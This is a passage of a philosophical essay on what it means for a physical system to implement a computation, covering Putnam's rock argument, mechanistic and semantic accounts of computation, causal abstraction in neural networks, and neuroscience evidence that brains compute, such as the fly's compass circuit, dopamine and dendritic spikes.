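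Automata with inputs are harder to implement. Block's machine from the first section, which tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, changes state only when a 1 arrives. The watch changes state whether or not a 1 arrives, so it doesn't implement Block's machine. But an object with an added memory that records every input would count as implementing it, because each possible history of inputs leaves the object in a different state, and we can label that state with the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs.

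One machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Oddly, once the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second, although it never tests anything. More generally, any two systems with the same dispositions to behave would implement the same automata, provided that they kept such records. Putnam had similarly concluded that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

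### States with parts

Chalmers responds by requiring more structure. He replaces single, unstructured states with a list of components and rules for how they interact, which is the kind of description he gives of the brain, and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. An object implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the regions affect one another as the rules specify.

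The alternating automaton can be built this way from two parts, left and right, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step, each part takes the opposite of the other's current value. Let A be the state in which both are 1, and B the state in which both are 0. Starting from A, the device runs A, B, A, B as before. But the rules also cover mixed states. If left is 1 and right is 0, left takes the opposite of 0 and right takes the opposite of 1, so nothing changes. To implement this device, the rock's left and right halves would have to respond to each other as the rules require for all four combinations of values. Grouping the minutes into odd and even doesn't make them do so. Putting a watch on each half wouldn't either, because neither watch reacts to the other.

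A brain has billions of interacting parts, so the requirement for implementing its organisation is far stricter. But Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that still meets his definition, in which every part records the previous state of every other part. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the system soon outgrows the known universe. Chalmers thinks his definition ought to exclude even these systems, and he leaves the missing condition as an open problem. This is a flaw in the definition, but it doesn't imply that rocks have minds. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers Putnam in a similar way, using interventions. A change to part of the physical system must have the effect that the matching change would have in the abstract computation, and an arbitrary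 labelling fails this test.

Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities can matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. The philosopher Tim Maudlin asked what would happen if someone blocked a connection that the system wasn't using. The system would no longer satisfy all the conditionals, so it would no longer implement the same computation, but everything that actually happened in it would be the same. It is hard to believe that blocking the connection could change or end an experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* lists this among the objections to computational accounts of consciousness.

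The objection is weaker against accounts of thinking. When we credit someone with working out an answer, we imply that she would have answered differently if the question had been different. A video of her goes through the same sequence of events, but it would play the same way whatever the question, and few people would say it is reasoning.

### Mechanisms and representations

Piccinini's mechanistic account adds a requirement about function. A computing system is a mechanism, meaning a set of organised parts that each have a function, and the system's own function is to process certain states or signals, which he calls vehicles, according to rules. The vehicles must be medium-independent, meaning that the rules depend only on differences among them, so voltages, water levels or gear positions would all do. On this account, the rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions. A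 stomach's parts do have functions, but how it processes food depends on the food's chemistry, so it doesn't compute either.

The mechanistic account also explains how a system can make mistakes in computing. A calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned, whereas a rock that is not in s4 at 12:03 has not. A purely causal account has trouble explaining the calculator's mistake, because the faulty calculator perfectly implements some other function that gives 5 for those inputs.

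Neal Anderson and Piccinini have since proposed a further test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Knowing a system's exact physical state must reveal no more and no less about the course of the computation than knowing its computational state does. Putnam's rock fails this test because its physical state reveals more. Someone who knows that the rock is in physical state s3 can tell that this is the third step of seven, but someone who knows only that it is in computational state A can't tell whether this is the first, third, fifth or seventh.

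The semantic account instead requires that a computing system's states represent something. Fodor's slogan for it was "no computation without representation", and Shagrir defends a version of it. The rock then computes nothing, because a and b don't stand for anything. How much the account excludes depends on what representation requires, and theories of representation differ widely. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, then a rock warming in the morning sun represents the time of day, and computation is everywhere again. If what a state represents depends on how an observer chooses to read it, Putnam's result holds in full again. The account also fits awkwardly with computer science, where the Turing machine in the first section that swaps 0s and 1s is a standard example of computation, even though its symbols need not stand for anything.

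### Computing something and computing everything

Even on Chalmers's account, a rock implements something, such as the automaton that has one state and stays in it. Limited pancomputationalism is the claim that every physical system performs at least one computation. Unlimited pancomputationalism, which Putnam's proof seemed to support, is the claim that every system performs every computation.

Critics think that even the limited version goes too far. Campbell and Yang's *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* discusses Copeland's attempt to avoid it by adding conditions to the counterfactual account. Piccinini avoids it by requiring that a computing system have the function of computing. Much of this dispute is about which systems to call computers. The argument from K can allow that rocks compute, because premise 3 concerns one particular computation, and a rock that implements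 a one-state automaton doesn't thereby implement K. The unlimited version would damage the argument, but it depends on accepting any mapping at all as an implementation.

Searle foresaw that a stricter definition might block his result about the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. He compares being a computation to being a chair. A natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it doesn't function as one until someone uses it that way. Similarly, he grants that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain that matches the running of a text editor, but insists that the pattern is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

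Searle grants nearly all that premise 3 needs. As Chalmers points out, an observer can choose which of many true descriptions of a system to use, but that choice doesn't make them true. If K is a causal pattern, then whether an AI system has that pattern is a question of fact, even if Searle prefers not to call it computation. Searle also argues that such patterns have no causal powers of their own and so can't explain thought, which is a reason to doubt premise 2.

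### A language model on a chip

A language model runs on chips whose transistors switch between high and low voltages. UVA Research Computing's *GPUs for Deep Learning* describes these chips' tensor cores, units that multiply large matrices using both higher- and lower-precision number formats. The network, however, is a set of equations linking millions of activations and weights. It isn't obvious whether the chip implements the network or only the arithmetic that simulates it.

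A language model and the chip that runs it can look like different kinds of computation. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) classes language models as nondigital because they encode information as values on continuous scales, while the chip is digital. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionist networks with continuous weights are supposed to implement analog computation even though they usually run on digital computers. But the chip stores every value as a finite string of bits, so it can implement only a rounded version of the network's equations.

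On the causal account, the chip implements both the arithmetic and this rounded network, because it passes the test that the rock failed. If an engineer stops the chip halfway, overwrites one stored activation and lets it resume, the later activations will differ as the network's equations require.

Chalmers requires a separate physical region for each component, but a chip uses the same circuits, and often the same memory, for one layer after another. He noticed a similar problem with virtual memory, where a computer moves data to wherever there is space. He suggests that in such cases the hardware implements a very detailed automaton, which in turn has a mathematical relation to the simpler one. This still differs from Copeland's wall with its wandering registers, because the computer itself records where each value is and uses that record to find it again, while in the wall only the person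 who draws up the labels keeps track.

Shagrir cautions that a computer simulating a neural network produces the right outputs, but its process may be very different from the one in a physical network. For instance, the units of a physical network might all act at once, while a computer works through them in batches. This difference matters little for a language model, because the model's equations determine which values depend on which, and the chip preserves those dependencies. It would matter if K included the timing of events in a brain.

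On the mechanistic account, the answer is plausibly also "both", since engineers designed the circuits to do arithmetic and loaded a program whose purpose is to run the network. The account also helps distinguish kinds of error. If a stray particle flips a bit, the chip has miscomputed. If the model replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chip and the network may both have worked perfectly. The reply is a mistake only relative to some further task, such as answering truthfully.

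On the semantic account, whether the chip computes depends on what its states represent. The bit strings represent numbers, at least by the engineers' convention, and that is enough for the chip to compute sums and the network's equations. It doesn't follow that any activation represents Australia. So someone who accepts this account can be sure that the chip is computing without knowing whether it computes anything about the world.

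Searle would reject all these answers. A computer may multiply six by eight by adding six repeatedly, and do the addition by manipulating binary digits. Searle holds that no level of this hierarchy is intrinsic to the physics. If the multiplication exists only relative to an observer, he argues, so do the 0s and 1s at the bottom, which are our interpretation of voltages. But we can test the higher levels in the same way as the lower ones. If the machine adds six repeatedly, changing the running total partway through will change the final answer by the same amount.

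One chip can implement several computations at once, which complicates the conclusion that "this AI system thinks". Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds, and suggests attributing each mind to a system together with a computation. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation also allow a single system to implement different complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds, and Shagrir counts this against that thesis, known as computational sufficiency.

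### Which algorithm does the network implement?

Arithmetic alone can't be K, because the same chip could multiply matrices for a weather forecast. If K is an algorithm for reasoning, a defender of premise 3 has to show that the trained network implements that algorithm, just as the chip implements the network. The problem of implementation then arises for the network as well as the chip.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops an account for such cases. Its example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two verdicts. On this account, a network implements the algorithm if some feature of its activity corresponds to each verdict, and changing that feature alters the answer as changing the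 verdict would. In a network trained on the task, researchers found no separate groups of neurons that played these roles. They found the verdicts after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity, so that each feature was spread over many neurons.

Rotation is a modest kind of relabelling. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any relabelling is allowed, however complicated, then any network maps onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different patterns of activity inside the network. These patterns therefore record the input, much like the record of inputs that let Chalmers's zero-printing machine pass for a prime-tester.

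Sutter and colleagues also showed the effect in practice, using untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom left the shop, and Tom gave the keys to". With a flexible enough mapping, their interventions on these models matched an algorithm for the task 100% of the time. Restricting the mappings to linear ones, such as rotations, avoids the problem. But networks may not encode everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

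Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping picks out a real way to control the network, so it counts as implementation on their minimal definition. But they deny that such a mapping always gives a good explanation. For example, a circuit might get the final answer in one step from all four objects and separately record whether the first pair match. Those two results determine whether the second pair match, so a suitable relabelling makes the circuit an implementation of the three-step algorithm, even though it never compares the second pair as a separate step.

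To solve this, they ask what the mapping predicts about new cases. If a child who has succeeded at the task with shapes and faces is using the general algorithm, she should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as she can tell them apart. A mapping that merely fits the cases already observed gives no reason to expect this. Copeland made much the same demand when he objected that Putnam's argument about the rock relied on labels chosen after the fact.

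To establish premise 3, someone would have to specify K in advance, find a mapping from the network to K, and show that the same mapping still works on inputs that weren't used to find it. Researchers can do this for small algorithms like the comparison of pairs. Nobody has yet described human thinking precisely enough to try it with K.

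## Brain circuits whose computations have been worked out

Premise 1 is that human thinking is computation of some kind, but the best direct evidence that any nervous system computes comes from the fruit fly. Its brain is small enough for researchers to identify the cells in a circuit, record from them and switch them on or off. In a few cases they can now describe a circuit at all three of Marr's levels: what it computes, the steps it uses, and which cells carry out each step.

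### The fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the fly's brain. A few dozen "compass neurons" cover it, each reaching into one wedge of the ring. In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, described how these neurons behave in a walking fly. They held the fly's head still and let it walk on a ball floating on air, inside a screen on which a bright stripe moved as the fly turned. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, so a microscope could record the whole ring at once. Only one stretch of the ring, about 80° wide, was active at any moment, and this "bump" of activity moved round the ring to match the fly's turns.

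Seelig and Jayaraman found that a scene with many features produced a single bump of nearly the same width as a stripe did. If the bump only marked where light fell on the eye, such a scene would have produced a broad, complicated pattern. In complete darkness the bump kept tracking the fly's turns, though errors built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the ring sometimes preserved its last direction for more than 30 seconds.

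Decades earlier, theorists had proposed a network with these properties, called a "ring attractor". Its neurons can be pictured in a circle, each exciting its near neighbours and, through other cells, inhibiting the rest. A cluster of active neurons stays active because its members excite one another, and it suppresses activity everywhere else. Since the connections are the same all the way round, the cluster can settle at any position. It stays there until input shifts it, so its position can store an angle.

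In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this by creating a false direction signal in the ring. They bred flies whose compass neurons become active under laser light, then aimed the laser at a part of the ring away from the existing bump. As a new bump formed there, the old one faded away. After the laser was switched off, the new bump shrank to a normal size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. The drift helped to rule out a simpler network in which the most active neuron silences all the others. In that network, bumps should sometimes vanish and reappear on the far side of the ring, but the flies' bumps slid from neighbour to neighbour. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls this the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor.

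*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) traces how the compass updates in darkness, through a separate population of neurons that carries the fly's turning speed and moves the bump round the ring. The laser experiment shows how the ring stores a direction but not how the fly steers by it, because creating a false bump mostly left the fly's behaviour undisturbed. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, by Mussells Pires, Abbott and Maimon, describes a circuit that connects the compass to steering by comparing the fly's heading with a goal direction and producing a signal to turn.

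Circuits with different wiring can perform the same function. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the differently wired head direction circuits of the fruit fly and the locust. Both worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's coped better with noise. This is a small-scale example of multiple realizability, though the differences in wiring still affect performance.

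Mammals have neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular direction, and their collective activity behaves like that of a ring attractor. But according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), nobody has yet been able to measure how those neurons connect to one another.

### Adding vectors

A crosswind can make a fly travel in a different direction from the one it faces. To find its way back to a place, the fly needs to work out its direction of travel, which it can do by adding vectors (quantities with a length and a direction).

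A row of neurons can represent a vector as a wave of activity. Each neuron stands for an angle from 0° to 360°, and activity rises and falls along the row as a sinusoid, a cosine-shaped curve. The height of the wave represents the vector's length, and the position of its peak represents the vector's direction. The circuit can add two vectors by adding their waves cell by cell, because the sum of two sinusoids of the same frequency is another sinusoid.

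Suppose one wave has height 3 and peaks at 0°, and another has height 4 and peaks a quarter-turn away, at 90°. A row of eight cells that receives both would have the following activity, measured above or below a resting level:

| Cell's angle | Wave of height 3 | Wave of height 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 135° | −2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
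| 180° | −3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 225° | −2.12 | −2.83 | −4.95 |
| 270° | 0.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 315° | 2.12 | −2.83 | −0.71 |

The sums lie on a single wave of height 5 that peaks at about 53°, between the second and third cells:

3 cos θ + 4 cos(θ − 90°) ≈ 5 cos(θ − 53°).

Someone who walks 3 miles north and then 4 miles east ends up 5 miles from the start, about 53° east of north. The row of cells computes the same distance and direction, though no single cell represents 3, 4 or 5.

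*Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) reports a circuit in the fly that works this way. The circuit starts with four populations of neurons, each carrying a sinusoidal copy of the compass bump. Each population corresponds to a direction relative to the fly's head: front left, front right, back left or back right. The motion of the scene across the fly's eyes indicates which way the fly is moving relative to its body, and this signal makes each population's wave taller or shorter according to how much of the movement is in that population's direction.

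All four waves still peak at the fly's heading, so the circuit has to shift them before adding them, which it does through its wiring. The cells send their axons to another structure, the fan-shaped body, where they arrive an eighth of its width to one side or the other. This shifts the waves by 45°. The axons of the two "back" populations contact the input ends of the receiving cells, which lie half the structure's width from those cells' output ends. That adds a half-turn, so those waves end up 135° from the heading.

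The receiving cells then add up the four waves. If the fly faces north but slides east, the front-right and back-right waves are tall and the other two are short. The two tall waves are equal and centred on north-east and south-east, so they add up to a wave centred on east. If the fly turns while still sliding to its own right, the compass bump moves, all four waves move with it, and the sum shifts to the new direction of travel.

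To test this account, Lyu and colleagues held flies in place in front of moving dots that simulated travel in six directions. They measured the heights of the four waves and added the waves together to predict where the bump in the receiving cells would be. The prediction closely matched the measured position with no adjustable parameters, though it assumed that the four populations contribute equally. Weighting the populations by their number of connections also gave a good match.

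When the experimenters silenced the compass neurons, a bump still formed but no longer tracked a landmark. When they weakened the "back" waves, the direction of travel encoded in the circuit aligned more closely with the heading. When they strengthened those waves, it shifted to about 180° from the heading, and weakening the "front" waves had the same effect.

The evidence has weaknesses. During these interventions, Lyu and colleagues recorded from the next cells along the pathway as a stand-in for the cells that do the adding. In three of the four interventions, they had to exclude about 70% of the flies for flying poorly. The wave grows with speed mainly when the fly travels forwards, so the circuit does not clearly represent the full length of the travel vector. But in a parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, Lu, Behbahani and Hamburg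 (2022) found the same change from body-centred to world-centred directions.

The circuit's parts affect one another as the steps of the calculation require. This distinguishes the circuit from the fly's shadow, which also turns when the fly turns, though nobody would say that it computes a direction. If vector addition is the right description, shortening two of the four vectors should move the answer in a particular direction, and it does. The rock in Putnam's argument fails this sort of test. Lyu and colleagues did not choose their labels to fit the outcome, since a cell's angle comes from its place in the anatomy and the same labels worked for each simulated direction of travel. The bump also meets the usual conditions for a representation. It stands for a direction, other circuits use it to steer, and it can be wrong, as it is after a long walk in the dark.

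The compass and the vector circuit support a broad version of the computational theory that includes analog computation. Nothing in them resembles the sentences of Fodor's language of thought. The heights of the waves depend on multiplying a heading signal by a movement signal, and Lyu and colleagues point out that multiplying inputs is also central to the "attention" mechanism in language models. But the similarity is limited to this one operation, which many quite different algorithms also use.

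### Dopamine and errors of prediction

Other evidence for premise 1 concerns learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal a quantity that computer scientists had already defined for machines that learn by trial and error. It is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the animal's situation at one moment and s′ its situation at the next. V is the amount of future reward the animal predicts from a situation, r is the reward it receives between s and s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

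Suppose a mouse hears a tone and predicts 0.5 units of reward. It then gets a drop of sugar water worth 1 unit and expects nothing more. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the mouse corrects its prediction by a fifth of the error, the prediction rises to 0.6, and the next error will be 0.4. Once the prediction reaches 1, a drop that arrives on schedule produces no error, and a missing drop produces an error of −1.

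Dopamine neurons appear to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. They fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. After training, the burst comes at the cue that predicts the reward, and if the reward fails to arrive, firing drops below its usual rate. When experimenters switch dopamine neurons on or off, animals often learn as if the error had changed. These findings made reward prediction error the standard account of what dopamine does in learning.

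Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the prediction-error account with an alternative. An animal that uses prediction errors learns forwards, by tracking how often reward follows a cue. It could instead learn backwards, by checking, after a reward, which cue came before it more often than chance would explain. Suppose a tone sounds 10 times and a drop of sugar water always follows, but another 40 drops arrive without a tone. An animal learning forwards would find that reward always follows the tone, while one learning backwards would find that the tone came before only 10 of the 50 drops. In Jeong and colleagues' algorithm, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

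They argued that the two accounts predict similar results under the conditions used in earlier experiments, and devised eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differ. In one, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Prediction errors should be largest for the first drops and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slowly acquiring a taste for sugar.

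In another test, the experimenters lengthened the gap between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. A more distant reward should make the tone less valuable and so weaken the dopamine response to it. The mice learned the new timing quickly, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. In a further test, one cue led to a second cue and then to a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Their simulation of the standard theory predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned.

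Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, the region they measured, does not signal reward prediction errors. Their evidence is strong against the usual versions of the theory but weaker against the theory as a whole, because the formula does not specify what counts as a "situation", and a theorist can divide the time between a cue and a reward in many ways. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out all of these, but they regard that freedom as a fault in the theory, since enough of it would make the formula impossible to refute. Another group had reported that the dopamine response shifts gradually from the reward back towards the cue during learning, as the standard theory predicts, but Jeong and colleagues saw no such shift.

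Later papers co-authored by Jeong add findings that a theory of dopamine must explain. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, report that the signal depends on how reliably a particular cue and a particular reward go together. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, studied the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward, and found it only when the pauses between trials were short compared with the trials themselves. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) raise an independent challenge in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*. They presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Animals still learned to connect the two, and inhibiting dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the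 cue abolished this learning. They suggest that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and not a measure of value.

Both sides in this dispute describe the brain as computing something, so premise 1 does not depend on which side is right. But the case shows that a precise, well-supported formula can last a long time without being the right one if another algorithm gives the same results on all the usual tests. Anyone trying to show that an AI system carries out the same computation as a brain faces this problem with both the brain and the machine.

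### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

The compass and dopamine studies began with recordings of neural activity. A newer method begins with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Such a map omits much, including how strongly each connection acts and how quickly each neuron responds. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* whether a guess about a circuit's purpose could supply the missing information.

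Researchers built an artificial network with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, arranged as in the part of the fly's brain that processes visual motion. Because they treated all neurons of a type as alike, only 734 numbers remained unknown. They set these by training the network to detect movement in video clips, using the same kind of learning procedure that developers use for language models. The training used no recordings from living flies. They then compared the artificial neurons' activity with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

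Some real neurons in this system respond more to light switching on, and others to light switching off. This preference is known for 32 of the cell types, and the median prediction of the ten best networks was right for all 32. The networks also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, that are known to respond to motion in a particular direction.

They also reproduced the main mechanism behind T4's preference. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from one side. When a bright edge crosses the middle first, the excitation gets through before the inhibition arrives. When the edge first crosses the side that supplies the inhibition, the inhibition has time to build up and cancels the excitation.

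Accurate prediction required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters predicted preferences for light or dark well but predicted direction poorly. Trained networks with only the average wiring between cell types predicted activity poorly.

Even wiring and training together did not always determine the mechanism. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with identical wiring. One type of T4 cell prefers upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the networks, but in others it preferred downward motion because two of its input cell types had swapped their preferences for light and dark. The two groups performed almost equally well on the motion task, with an average error of 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed one.

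The model leaves out electrical connections between neurons and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond, and it wrongly predicts how at least one cell type responds to flashes. It is also built on the assumption that the circuit's function is to detect motion. Training on that task improved the predictions, which supports the assumption, but in this case decades of research had already suggested the right task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the wiring, without training a network, that six other cell types help the fly see shapes. Experiments will have to test that prediction.

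Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) extended the approach beyond vision in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, using the fly's connectome to trace paths from sensation to movement, such as from tasting sugar to feeding. Maps of mammalian brains are still partial. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) combines wiring and recorded activity for about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

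### From steering towards reasoning

Thinking, unlike steering, lets a person combine familiar elements in new ways. Someone who can sort fruit by colour and letters by address doesn't have to learn from scratch how to sort letters by colour. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neural basis of this ability in two monkeys.

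The monkeys saw an object on a screen and answered by looking towards one of the screen's corners. In the shape task they looked to the upper left if the object resembled a bunny and to the lower right if it resembled a letter T. In the colour task they looked to the upper right for red and the lower left for green. In a mixed task they judged colour but used the shape task's corners, looking to the upper left for green and the lower right for red. Nobody told the monkeys when the task had changed, so they had to work it out from whether their answers earned juice.

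Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from over a thousand neurons in five brain regions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read information off the activity of many neurons at once. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for flexible behaviour, a probe trained to tell red from green during the colour task also worked during the mixed task. The probe could not have been detecting eye movements, because the two tasks used different corners. A probe trained on eye movements in the shape task also worked in the mixed task. So the mixed task appears to use one pattern of activity, or "subspace", from each of the other tasks.

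During the mixed task, information about colour appeared about 63 milliseconds before information about the eye movement, and the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the movement signal that followed. If the monkeys had last used those corners for shape, they began a block of the mixed task behaving as if shape still mattered. As they discovered the change, the accuracy of the colour probe rose from 64% to 69%, while the accuracy of the shape probe fell from 53% to 49%, about chance.

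This is closer to reasoning than anything in the fly, because the monkeys worked out from feedback which rule applied and then used it. But the evidence that the brain computes in this way is weaker, because Tafazoli and colleagues recorded activity without changing it. A fluctuation in attention, for example, might strengthen both the colour signal and the later movement signal, even if neither caused the other. The study also covers only three tasks, which the monkeys had practised for months. The colour pattern carried over between tasks less well or not at all in the other regions.

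Brains do not always share patterns between tasks. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, recorded from a different part of the prefrontal cortex while monkeys performed two versions of a reaching task, and found that each version used largely separate neurons. Sharing makes it easier to apply old learning to a new task, while separation keeps tasks from interfering with each other, so a brain might well do both. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports both in 20 simulated networks that had each learned five decision tasks. The networks used largely the same patterns for four of the tasks and a nearly independent one for the fifth, which required them to remember options presented one after another.

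People can correctly follow a new combination of familiar rules on the first attempt. *Cognitive Control* (2024), a review, describes brain-imaging experiments in which probes trained on the components of familiar tasks also worked on new combinations, again in the lateral prefrontal cortex. This suggests that human brains reuse parts of tasks too. But brain imaging averages over very large numbers of neurons, so it cannot show how the neurons carry out the rules.

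Together these studies make it hard to deny that nervous systems compute, and they support premise 1 more strongly for perception, navigation and simple learning than for thought. Evolution tends to reuse what works, which gives some reason to expect similar computations elsewhere in the brain. Kim and colleagues note that the compass's arrangement of local excitation and long-range inhibition occurs in many brain areas and many species, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that circuits for vector arithmetic could serve purposes other than navigation. However, the circuits worked out so far are not a random sample of what brains do, because researchers chose them partly for looking tractable. A heading is a single angle that an experimenter can control, and in the fly the cells that represent it are arranged in a ring. Nobody knows which quantities to look for when a person realises that a friend's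 excuse doesn't make sense. The models in these studies also leave out features of neurons and memory, some of which may matter more for thought than for steering.

The gap is widest for language. Researchers have not mapped a circuit for language in any animal, and they cannot silence chosen cell types in healthy people to see which sentences those people stop understanding. They rely mostly on brain imaging, the effects of injury and, increasingly, language models that predict brain activity. A defender of premise 1 can reasonably expect understanding a sentence to turn out to be a computation, but cannot yet point to a circuit and say which computation it is.

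## What computational accounts of the brain do not yet capture

Most models of brain circuits treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs, and treat the wiring as the only way neurons affect one another. Both simplifications go back to McCulloch and Pitts, and experiments have cast doubt on both. These findings may show that current models are too simple, or that one version of the computational theory is wrong, without showing that the brain doesn't compute. A few critics do conclude that it doesn't, but they rely less on particular experiments than on what they think computation leaves out.

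### How much a single neuron computes

A pyramidal neuron, the most common kind of excitatory cell in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. *Local processors* (2026) explains that dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, so several inputs on one branch can have a greater combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Before they discovered this, neuroscientists had long regarded dendrites as passive cables that carry inputs to the cell body.

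Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks had to predict from the neuron's inputs, millisecond by millisecond, whether it would fire. The researchers first tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated this model almost perfectly, but imitating the pyramidal neuron took a network of seven layers with 128 channels in each.

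*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behavior of one simulated cortical neuron. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly to a chemical signal when the membrane around them is already excited. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

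The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on the network's design as well as on the cell, so it does not show that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated cell with a unit whose internal memories fade slowly. The earlier network had about 10 million adjustable numbers, while the new unit reached the same standard with about 53,000. A version that first sums neighbouring inputs, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only 8,000. Imitation by artificial networks is a safer way to compare cells with one another. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), networks of a given size consistently imitate models of human pyramidal neurons less well than models of rat ones.

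In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) report a new kind of dendritic spike, recorded in samples of human cortex. Typical spikes are the same size however strong the stimulus is, but these were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as it grew stronger. A dendrite with such spikes can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot, because if either input alone exceeds the threshold, both together will too.

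Gidon and colleagues showed the XOR operation in a model based on their recordings, not in living tissue. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated the kind of irregular input that a neuron might receive in a working brain. The simulated neuron could still compute XOR when inputs arrived at scattered times, whether on one branch or several, but not when they all arrived at once.

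It is less clear how often neurons use such abilities. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) tested how well one can predict a neuron's recorded activity from its separate relationships with other neurons, ignoring all effects of combinations. This method cannot detect XOR, since neither input alone gives any information about the output. Yet these simple models accounted for about 90% of the variability in a typical neuron's activity in two areas of the mouse brain, and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. However, Lynn chose the neurons that predicted best, and these may not connect to the neuron being predicted. The recordings from one of the mouse areas, the hippocampus, also divided time into 30-millisecond windows, which are too coarse to show the timing that Beniaguev and colleagues' networks had to match.

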